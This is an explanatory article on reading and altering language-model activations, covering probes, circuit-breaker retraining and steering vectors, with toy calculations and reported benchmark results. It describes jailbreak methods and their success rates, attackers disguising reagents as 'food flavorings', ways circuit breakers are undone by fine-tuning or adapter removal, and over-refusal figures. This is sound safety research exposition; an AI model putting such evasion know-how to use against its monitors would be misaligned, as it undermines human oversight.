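# Monitoring and interrupting a language model through its internal activations

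## How a language model's activations can be read and changed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from the text it is given. Whoever runs the model can record these numbers, and can also overwrite them before the computation continues. Recorded activations can be used to detect a harmful request or to stop an answer partway through, while overwriting them shifts the model's behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Google uses to read activations in its Gemini models.

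Activations are hard to interpret because nobody decided what the numbers stand for, the way a programmer decides what a variable called "harmful" stands for. Training adjusts billions of internal settings, the weights, until the model's predictions are good, and the activations are whatever those weights produce. A researcher who finds a pattern in the activations has to work out from evidence what it stands for, and the same evidence often fits several interpretations.

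### From text to activations

Braun (2026) describes step by step how a language model produces text in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might be number 1777). A table turns that number into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

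An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. The model computes new activations for every text, using the same weights.

Most methods that read or change activations do so in the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use this name for the vector that the network maintains for each token from layer to layer. Each layer takes its input from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original entry in the embedding table and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each addition remains in the vector unless a later layer cancels it, so a change made at a middle layer can still affect the output.

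The same paper points out that you could rotate the whole space of residual-stream vectors, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 17th number in the vector to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions in the space instead.

### Concepts as directions

A direction in the space of activations is a list of coefficients, one for each number in an activation. Multiplying each number by its coefficient and adding the products gives a score for how far the activation lies along that direction. For surprisingly many concepts, this score separates texts that involve the concept from texts that don't. In a well-known example from early word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In language models, researchers have found usable directions for sentiment,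 truth and the refusal of requests. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models on plain true and false statements. In the two larger models, a direction fitted only to statements comparing the size of two numbers also separated true from false translations of Spanish words, with over 95% accuracy.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect concepts to lie along directions. It points out that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so a later layer can detect a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction, but not if it is stored in a more complicated way. This argument explains why directions would be convenient, but it doesn't prove that any particular concept is stored as one. Braun separates a weak hypothesis (some concepts are approximately directions)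 from a strong one (all or nearly all are), and judges the strong one almost certainly false.

The best-known exception is how models represent the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle. A single line can't keep the days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. The researchers also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for calculations such as "two days after Friday".

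The circle may be only a curve that researchers drew through seven points, one for each day of the week. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Mentioning a time of day, such as late evening, shifted a day's activation toward the next day's by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much.

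A further complication is that models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to store five features (a feature being a unit of representation that stands for one concept) in only two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The price is interference: neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour's direction. High-dimensional spaces have far more room for directions that are nearly perpendicular, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a proof that the number of features can grow exponentially with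 the number of neurons, even if later layers must extract each one with a linear formula. For anyone reading a score, this means that some of it may come from unrelated concepts. (Sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into a large dictionary of features, are one response.)

### A probe worked by hand

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's state. The simplest kind can be worked out by hand. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, the training data might be (3,1) and (5,1) from harmful answers, and (1,1) and (1,3) from harmless ones.

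The harmful pair averages (4,1) and the harmless pair (1,2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference of means, (3,−1), which is the direction. An activation (x₁, x₂) therefore gets the score 3x₁ − x₂. The midpoint of the two averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 6, which is a natural threshold above which the probe flags a text.

| Activation | Where it comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
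| (3,1) | harmful example | 8 |
| (5,1) | harmful example | 14 |
| (1,1) | harmless example | 2 |
| (1,3) | harmless example | 0 |
| (4,2) | new text | 10 |

The new text scores 10, so the probe flags it. Real probes do the same with thousands of coordinates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its safeguards for Claude, gives the basic formula as p = σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of coefficients, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (3,−1) and b = −6, the new text gets σ(4), or about 0.98. A text has many tokens and so yields many scores, which a monitor has to combine. Doing this well while an answer is still streaming, or across a very long document, is a separate engineering problem.

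*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, gives one reason to use the difference of means as w, even though other choices often classify the training examples better. Its short proof applies only if the model encodes the concept by some linear formula, even if nobody knows the coefficients. Any such formula must give the harmful examples a higher average score than the harmless ones. Adding the difference of means to an activation raises the formula's score by exactly the gap between those averages. So adding (3,−1) pushes toward "harmful" under every candidate formula, and no other direction guarantees this.

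### Thresholds and errors

The four examples above are unusually easy to separate. Suppose we add a fifth, a harmless question about storing pesticides safely, with the activation (4,3). It scores 9, so the probe flags it at a threshold of 6. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, here one in three. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here zero. Raising the threshold to 9.5 clears the pesticide question, but the probe then misses the harmful example that scores 8, and the false negative rate rises to one half. No threshold makes both rates zero, because a harmless text scores higher than a harmful one. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better direction or a better kind of classifier.

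The tolerable false positive rate depends on how rare harmful exchanges are and on what happens after a flag. If a hundred out of a million exchanges are harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about a thousand false alarms, or ten for every harmful exchange. That would be bad if every flag led to a refusal, but it is much less of a problem in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends the flagged ones to a monitor that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag liberally for this reason. The false positive and false negative rates also depend on the data used to measure them. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on, can change either rate even if the threshold stays the same.

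### Retraining, altering, reading

Methods that work through activations fall into three kinds, and they ask for different things.

Retraining the weights can stop the harmful activations from arising. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model on harmful texts until its activations on them are at right angles to the original ones. They also train it on harmless texts to keep its other activations unchanged. In the toy example, the text that used to give (3,1) might afterwards give (−1,3), while the text that gave (1,1) still gives (1,1). This method requires access to the weights and both sets of texts. It needs no threshold, and the retrained model takes no more compute to run than the old one. With this method alone, though, the operator does not learn that someone tried to get harmful output.

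Researchers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. Subtracting the difference of means from the flagged activation (4,2) gives (1,3), which scores 0 and matches one of the harmless examples. A vector that researchers add or subtract in this way is called a steering vector. They need labelled examples to compute it, software that can change activations during a run, and a choice of strength. Plain steering has no threshold, which is convenient but means that the same subtraction also applies to harmless texts. It moves the harmless activation (1,1) to (−2,2), which scores −8 and is far from any of the examples. Braun reviews evidence that strong steering degrades the text and that, for many behaviours, a vector that works on average has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Activation capping, a more selective variant, changes an activation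 only when its score leaves a set range.

The remaining option is to compute a score from the activations and use it to decide whether to stop the answer, replace it with a refusal, or pass the exchange to a stronger monitor. This requires labelled examples, read access to the activations, a threshold for the score, and a decision about what to do when the score crosses it. If the score stays below the threshold, the model's output is unchanged.

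Zou and colleagues compared retraining a model with reading its activations with probes. They used the same training data for both methods and set the probes' threshold so that both refused harmless requests about equally often. The original Mistral 7B complied 80.6% of the time on average across plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. This fell to 19.0% with a linear probe that halted the answer, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe, and 11.2% with retraining. These figures probably overstate the probes' effectiveness, since the attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them.

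Reading and changing activations differs from text filtering, in which a separate program inspects the words of the request or the answer. A text filter needs no access to the model's interior and can be moved from one model to another, whereas a direction found in one model is meaningless in a model from a different training run. But a good text filter is usually a language model itself, and Kramár and colleagues note that running a comparably capable one over every exchange could double the cost. A probe adds only a little arithmetic because the activations already exist. It may also detect disguised content that a text filter misses. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent in the answer alone. To give a useful answer, the model still has to compute what the code words refer to, so the activations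 plausibly carry a trace of their meaning.

### Two questions for an audit

Someone auditing a developer's claims about such a method needs to ask whether it works, meaning whether the score predicts the behaviour or whether changing the activation changes the behaviour. Whether the direction represents the concept it is named after is a separate question, and a good answer to either question is weak evidence about the other.

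The direction that best predicts a property from a model's activations may not be the best one for changing the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes to Llama-2-7B's activations to predict the birth years of 8,000 people. To test each probe's direction, they took the activation for a person born in the 1920s, replaced its position along that direction with that of someone born in the 1980s, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the 1980s. Ordinary least squares predicted birth years best, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. But transplants along the least-squares direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no transplant, while transplants along the ridge direction reduced it to 7.1.

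The cause is how the fit sets its coefficients. If the axes are chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, each coefficient equals the coordinate's covariance with the target divided by its variance. When a coordinate hardly varies, dividing by its tiny variance can turn even an accidental covariance into a huge coefficient. Ridge regression limits this by adding a constant to the denominator. Part of the least-squares probe's lead is surely overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. But the same failure appeared in a toy model for which they could list every possible input up to a fixed length.

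Marks and Tegmark found the opposite case, a direction that changes behaviour but is mislabelled. They added various directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements and measured how far the model moved toward calling them true, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for real truths). The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements about cities scored 0.77. A direction found by logistic regression on the same statements scored only 0.13, though it classified statements about as accurately. But the difference of means between probable and improbable text, which included no true or false statements, scored 0.70. This may be because the true statements in the translations they tested on were also overwhelmingly the probable ones. They also could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their data.

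The toy example has the same flaw. If both harmful answers happened to contain chemical jargon and neither harmless one did, (3,−1) could just as well be the jargon direction, and every number in the table would be the same. Real "harmful versus harmless" directions have a similar problem, because when a model refuses harmful requests, the two sets of examples differ in both harmfulness and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.16 (0 would be exactly perpendicular). A direction taken from carelessly matched examples could track harmfulness, refusal, or a mix of the two.

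A name that fits a direction at the start of a conversation may also stop fitting later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separates factual from non-factual answers. The first direction they found reversed when the conversation declared it "opposite day", so they added such cases to the training data and found one that did not reverse in those cases. Then they replayed a scripted conversation about machine consciousness. On questions related to that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the new direction reversed too, and answers that had scored as non-factual at the beginning scored as factual by the end. Scores on basic science questions hardly moved, so a test using only those questions would have missed the reversal.

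## Circuit breakers: retraining a model so that harmful answers break off

A monitor that reads a score along a named direction depends on how accurately the name describes that direction. Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues published in June 2024, doesn't use a named direction. It retrains a model on examples of harmful text until the activations that used to accompany such text no longer occur, and harmful answers then break off into gibberish. They called this a circuit breaker, and other researchers have since used the name for similar defences. The training examples alone determine what "harmful" covers, so it is still uncertain whether the method captures the intended meaning.

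### The training texts and the two copies of the model

The method needs two sets of texts. The harmful set pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write these across many categories of harm, and threw out any that closely resembled the requests they planned to test on. The retain set consists of text the model should handle as before. Theirs included ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

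Llama-3-8B already refused most harmful requests, so its activations on such a request might reflect the coming refusal more than the harmful content. The researchers therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse. Without the answer-only examples, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average instead of 2.5%. Leaving out the refusals lowered attack success to 0.6% but made the model's ordinary answers worse.

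Training uses two copies of the model. One is the original, with its weights frozen. The other has an adapter, a set of small extra matrices added to the existing ones in every layer up to the 20th, and training changes only the adapter. Both copies process the same texts, and a program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

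### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For harmful text, the loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|).

Here h is the original model's activation on the harmful text at one of the chosen layers, h′ is the activation at the same place in the copy with the adapter, h · h′ is the sum of the products of their coordinates, and |h| is the length of h. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

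Suppose the original activation is h = (3,1), the harmful example from the toy probe. The adapter adds nothing at the start, so h′ is also (3,1). If training moves h′ to (1,2), the dot product h · h′ is 3 + 2 = 5, the lengths are √10 and √5, and the cosine is 5/√50, or about 0.71.

| New activation h′ | Cosine with (3,1) | Loss L_s |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,2) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (−1,3) | 0 | 0 |
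| (−3,−1) | −1 | 0 |

Once the new activation reaches a right angle, the loss is zero and training stops turning it further. The length of h′ doesn't affect the loss, so (−10,30) works as well as (−1,3), though in practice Zou and colleagues found that the lengths often grew dramatically. In two dimensions there is only one line at right angles to (3,1), but these models have activations with 4,096 coordinates, which leaves 4,095 perpendicular dimensions, and the loss is the same for all of them. This is probably why the output turns incoherent, because later layers receive a vector unlike anything they learned to process.

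For text in the retain set, the loss is the ordinary distance between the old activation r and the new one r′:

L_r = |r − r′|.

If r is (1, 1) and r′ has moved to (1.3, 1.4), the difference is (0.3, 0.4) and the loss is 0.5. This loss measures changes in length as well as direction.

Training minimises a weighted sum, L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, whose weights change over time:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α t/2T,

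where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant, set to 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Mistral 7B. With α = 10 and T = 150, the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 at step 75, and 5 and 5 at the end. Early training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful text, and later training pays increasing attention to limiting the damage elsewhere. With the toy values above, the total loss at step 75 would be 7.5 × 0.71 + 2.5 × 0.5, or about 6.6.

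### What happens when the model runs

Retraining builds the interruption into the model's weights. Despite the name "circuit breaker", no part of the finished model computes a harmfulness score, compares it with a threshold or halts the answer. The model processes every text in the same way, but on text like the harmful set, this processing no longer produces a useful answer.

Zou and colleagues showed this by giving both copies of a model the opening words of an answer about making an illegal drug. At layer 5, before the layers they had trained on, the two copies' activations stayed close. From layer 10 on, the cosines dropped sharply before the model had written any words of its own. Mistral 7B then produced word fragments such as "ain", "ista" and "iste", several times each. With a slightly different opening, the activations diverged only after the model had begun to answer. The researchers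 report that answers under attack commonly start on topic and become meaningless before revealing anything harmful.

A user who triggers a circuit breaker sees nonsense without an explanation. The researchers suggested adding a probe that detects the divergence, so that the system could stop and display a message.

The researchers compared rerouting with probes that do detect harmful content. The probes use activations from layer 16 of Mistral 7B or the last layer of Llama-3-8B. If any token in the answer scores above the threshold, the system stops and substitutes a refusal. On Llama-3-8B, average attack success was 32.6% with no defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral 7B, however, the neural-network probe did slightly better than rerouting against hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety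 training), with attack success of 5.2% against 6.8%. Both methods cover the whole answer instead of only the request, and much of the benefit may come from this, although the attackers didn't try to evade the probes.

### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the retrained models with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. A language model judged whether each answer complied, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

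| Type of attack | Mistral 7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Automated search (TAP-Transfer) | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Automated search (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Automated search (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
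| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Start of the answer supplied | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input vectors altered | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activations altered | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The result was striking at the time because training had included none of these attacks. The main alternative was adversarial training, which trains a model against a particular attack. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against a version of Mistral 7B trained to resist it, but TAP-Transfer still succeeded 68.7% of the time.

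The retraining reduced ordinary abilities only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Mistral 7B went from 59.1% to 58.9% and Llama-3-8B from 65.6% to 65.0%. On MT-Bench, where chat answers are graded out of ten, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama from 8.05 to 8.00. The adversarially trained Mistral scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B also refused more harmless requests from real users, 31 out of 500 compared with 11 before the retraining.

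The researchers also retrained LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images, and tested it on 133 harmful combinations of image and text. Retraining reduced the share of these requests it complied with from 77.4% to 2.3%. When the researchers altered the images to induce compliance, retraining reduced the share from 91.0% to 14.3%. Telling the original model to avoid harmful answers lowered compliance to 12.0% on the unaltered images but didn't help on the altered ones (96.2%).

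In the agent experiment, Llama-3-8B could call software functions, such as one that sends email. It carried out 58 of 100 harmful requests before retraining and 8 after. When the researchers forced its answer to begin with a function call, it carried out 82 before and 14 after. Its score on a test of harmless function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

### Is the defence "attack-agnostic"?

Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic. They argue that attacks change the prompt, but the model uses the same representation to produce a harmful answer whichever attack elicited it. Disrupting that representation should then stop every attack, including ones not yet invented. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) base their own defence on the same premise, that a representation can still stand for the same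 concept when the wording changes. The argument is appealing, but it depends on several assumptions about harmful representations.

Circuit breakers depend on the model representing content as harmful even when an attack has tricked it into writing that content. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured Llama-3.1-8B's activations along separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. With one attack, the harmfulness signal was missing while the model read the prompt but strong while it wrote the answer, as the method requires. With another, the activations looked harmless during the prompt, and the harmfulness signal rose only moderately during the answer. The researchers also retrained the model with circuit breakers, had a judge rate the harmfulness of its answers, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The average rating fell only from 0.35 to 0.28 on the attack with the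 weaker signal, but from 0.46 to 0.07 across three other attacks.

Different kinds of harm must also have enough in common for the harmful set to cover them. Zou and colleagues tested this by training separate versions of Llama-3-8B on six categories of harm. The version trained only on cybercrime let through 4.4% of cybercrime attacks, but 51.2% of those about chemical and biological weapons and 80.1% of those about misinformation. A version trained on a broad category of harmful requests did much better, letting through at most 20.6% of attacks in any category. Mistral 7B also generalised better than Llama-3-8B. Still, if all harmful content shared one representation, training on any category would have protected against the rest. Developers therefore need to anticipate which kinds of harm to train against, even if they may not need to anticipate specific attacks.

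The argument also assumes that only activations like the old ones can produce a harmful answer. The loss penalises just one direction for each activation, so the model could still reach the same answer through one of the thousands of others. Later tests defeated the defence, although Simko and colleagues note that many of the answers from one strong attack were too garbled to use.

Finally, harmless text must produce different activations from harmful text. If a question about a drug's health effects produces nearly the same activations as a request for its recipe, disrupting one will disrupt the other. Simko and colleagues point out that neither loss directly pushes the two sets of activations apart. The retain loss protects the harmless questions in the retain set, but that protection may not extend to similar questions.

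### Robustness and refusals in later tests

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), circuit breakers again made Mistral 7B more resistant to attack, cutting attack success on HarmBench from 55.4% to an average of 14.0% over three training runs.

Circuit breakers have worked less well on some other models. Chua and colleagues found that the recipe for Llama barely worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, so they trained for 500 steps instead of 150, used larger batches and tried other layers. The average harmfulness rating still fell only from 0.63 to 0.51, compared with 0.43 to 0.12 on Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen itself may not be the cause, since their harmful set was different from the one that Zou and colleagues describe. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got substantial protection on a Qwen model of the same generation and size.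 But their method did less for two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, attack success on HarmBench fell only from 55.4% to 52.8%. The largest drop on either model was from 79% to 54%, for one multi-message attack on a distilled Qwen-7B. Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may represent content differently, but they did not test this.

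*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a contrary result. The original Llama-3 responded safely to 84 of 100 prompts produced by GCG, and the version with circuit breakers to only 65. This comparison may be weak evidence on its own, because it is small and because the paper describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a predefined refusal direction, which representation rerouting does not do.

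Whether circuit breakers make a model refuse more harmless requests seems to depend on what the harmful set contains. Chua and colleagues found practically no change on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 10.9% of the harmless XSTest questions before and 11.3% after. Lu and colleagues found a large increase after extending the harmful set to cover attacks spread over several messages, which Zou and colleagues had left out of scope. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rates of three such attacks from 58.5%, 25.0% and 34.0% to 16.5%, 0.5% and 10.0%. Refusals rose from 6.8% to 23.6% on XSTest and from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

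In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 1.7% to 6.7% with only single-message harmful examples, and to 34% with the longer conversations added. Lu and colleagues plotted the activations and found harmless borderline questions mixed in with the harmful ones. Conversations that approach a harmful goal through innocent-looking steps probably make this overlap worse, because much of their text resembles what a legitimate user might write.

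### Later defences of the same family

Most later methods also move harmful activations but change the target. Lu and colleagues added a loss that pushes activations for refusals of harmful requests to be orthogonal to those for harmless borderline questions. On Llama-3-8B, this gave about the same protection as circuit breakers, with refusal rates of 8.4% on XSTest and 8% on OR-Bench. The OR-Bench figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the borderline training examples came from the same source as that test. Simko and colleagues instead move harmful activations toward a common point. Their loss encourages each one to be closer, by a set margin, to the average of the new harmful activations than to its own original position.

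*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) introduces RepBend, which replaces the cosine in the loss with ordinary distance. Distance can grow without limit, whereas a cosine loss stops at a right angle, so the developers have to stop training at the right moment. When Chua and colleagues reimplemented RepBend on Qwen-2.5-7B, almost no attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless question in XSTest, so the low attack success rate doesn't show that it could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

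Chua and colleagues' own method, HARC, trains the model so that harmful text activates the harmfulness and refusal directions together. The aim is for the model to refuse instead of producing gibberish. HARC reduced the average harmfulness rating to 0.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the retrained models refused less often on XSTest than the originals. It also misses attacks that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. All these comparisons come from researchers who retrained a competitor's method to compare it with their own, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

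### How to check a model with circuit breakers

An auditor with the weights of both the original and the retrained model can compare their activations. The cosine similarity between the two should drop towards zero on harmful text, from the first trained layer onwards, and stay near 1 on harmless text at every layer. This comparison is most useful on texts the developer didn't train on: unfamiliar categories of harm, other languages, long conversations and harmless questions about dangerous subjects. If the similarity stays near 1 on a harmful text, the training has had little effect on how the model processes it. Because a model might still produce a harmful answer from its new activations, low similarity is weaker evidence that the training worked, and the auditor also has to read the answers.

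The choice of test can greatly change a model's measured refusal rate on harmless requests. In *FalseReject* (2025), the same Llama-3.1-8B model refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 48.1% of those in a new, harder test. The older tests have also become too easy for recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates between 0.4% and 2.8% on XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% on the harder prompts from *FalseReject*. XSTest is also a poor choice for the 2024 models because it was in their retain set. Auditors can use activations to find harder prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts whose activations lie near the boundary between safe and harmful, and models refused these far more often than the general pool.

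A program that counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss a harmless request that ended in gibberish, so Zou and colleagues also counted answers made of highly improbable text. A deployed product may also have a separate filter in front of the model. On a hard version of OR-Bench, such a filter blocked 17.4% of harmless prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. To find out what the retraining did, an auditor should test the model without the filter.

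A model with circuit breakers needs retesting whenever someone trains it further. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, but the protection quickly wore off when they trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. When Chua and colleagues deliberately tried to remove the protection from Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers partially resisted up to about 400 harmful examples, compared with about 160 for HARC. Rerouting seems to block access to an ability without erasing it, and in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), removing the adapter undid its effect. Anyone who can download the weights can therefore try to remove the protection, and a company that keeps its weights private still has to retest after each of its own updates.

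## Steering vectors tested on dozens of behaviours and hundreds of concepts

Unlike circuit breakers, steering doesn't change a model's weights. Researchers name a steering vector after the examples they computed it from, so one computed from flattering and unflattering answers is called a "sycophancy vector". They can measure whether adding it makes the model more sycophantic, how consistently it does so, and what else changes. Early demonstrations covered a handful of behaviours. Larger tests have since shown that many vectors work only on some prompts, and that vectors often change other behaviours too.

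### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced the method that many later tests use. It starts from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For myopia, the question might be whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each question becomes two prompts that differ only in their last letter. One ends with the letter of the myopic answer, such as "B", and the other ends with the letter of the alternative, "A". The model processes both prompts, and a program records the model's activation at the answer letter at one chosen layer.

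The steering vector is the average difference within these pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here n is the number of questions, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ is the other answer, and a(x, y) is the activation at the answer letter. The result equals the difference of means from the toy probe, but both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its topic and wording mostly cancel out. The letters cancel only if the answer that shows the behaviour is assigned to each letter about equally often. If the myopic answer were always B, the vector would partly be a direction for the letter B.

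While the model answers a new prompt, the program adds a multiple of v to the activation h at the chosen layer, for every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should increase the behaviour, and a negative α should reduce it.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 questions per behaviour that they had not used to build the vectors. In the 13B model, the average probability of the answer showing "survival instinct" was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 when they added the vector (α = 1) and 0.28 when they subtracted it (α = −1). But the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell either way, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 when they added the vector and 0.56 when they subtracted it.

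The results also depended on the answer format. GPT-4 rated how strongly each behaviour showed in free-form answers from the smaller 7B model, on a scale up to 10. In these answers, adding the sycophancy vector did raise the average rating, from 0.58 to 1.26. The refusal rating stayed at about 4.6 whether the refusal vector was added or subtracted, although the probability of refusal had ranged from 0.56 to 0.86 in the 13B model's multiple-choice answers.

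### What changes as the multiple grows

In the toy example, the steering vector is (3,−1), and the two harmful examples score 8 and 14. Adding multiples of the vector to the harmless activation (1,1) gives:

| α | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | 7 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 2 | (7, −1) | 22 |
| 5 | (16, −4) | 52 |

Each unit of α adds v · v = 10 to the score. At α = 1 the activation scores about as high as the two harmful examples, and at α = 2 it scores well above both. The later layers then receive unfamiliar input, as they do with circuit breakers.

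A large multiple of the steering vector also outweighs everything else in the activation. With α = 5, the harmless activations (1,1) and (1,3) become (16,−4) and (16,−2), which point in almost the same direction. Models like Llama rescale the resulting activation to a standard size before each layer computes with it, so the part that distinguishes one text from another shrinks as α grows.

Strong steering can also degrade the text a model writes. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made free-form answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they kept to a limited range. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model toward altruism made it more generous in economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give away. At high strengths, though, its answers became less varied, its stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice, and it occasionally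 switched between English and Chinese.

A model damaged by steering can still score well on a narrow test of the target behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from sycophancy, therefore chooses the steering strength on a separate set of questions and keeps it below the level at which one of the models starts to collapse.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another major limitation of plain addition. Plain addition doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour the model is already showing, so the same α can produce different amounts of the behaviour in different contexts. Activation capping avoids this problem.

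### Questions that moved the wrong way

Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets of questions about an AI assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous tendencies. The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to evaluate it.

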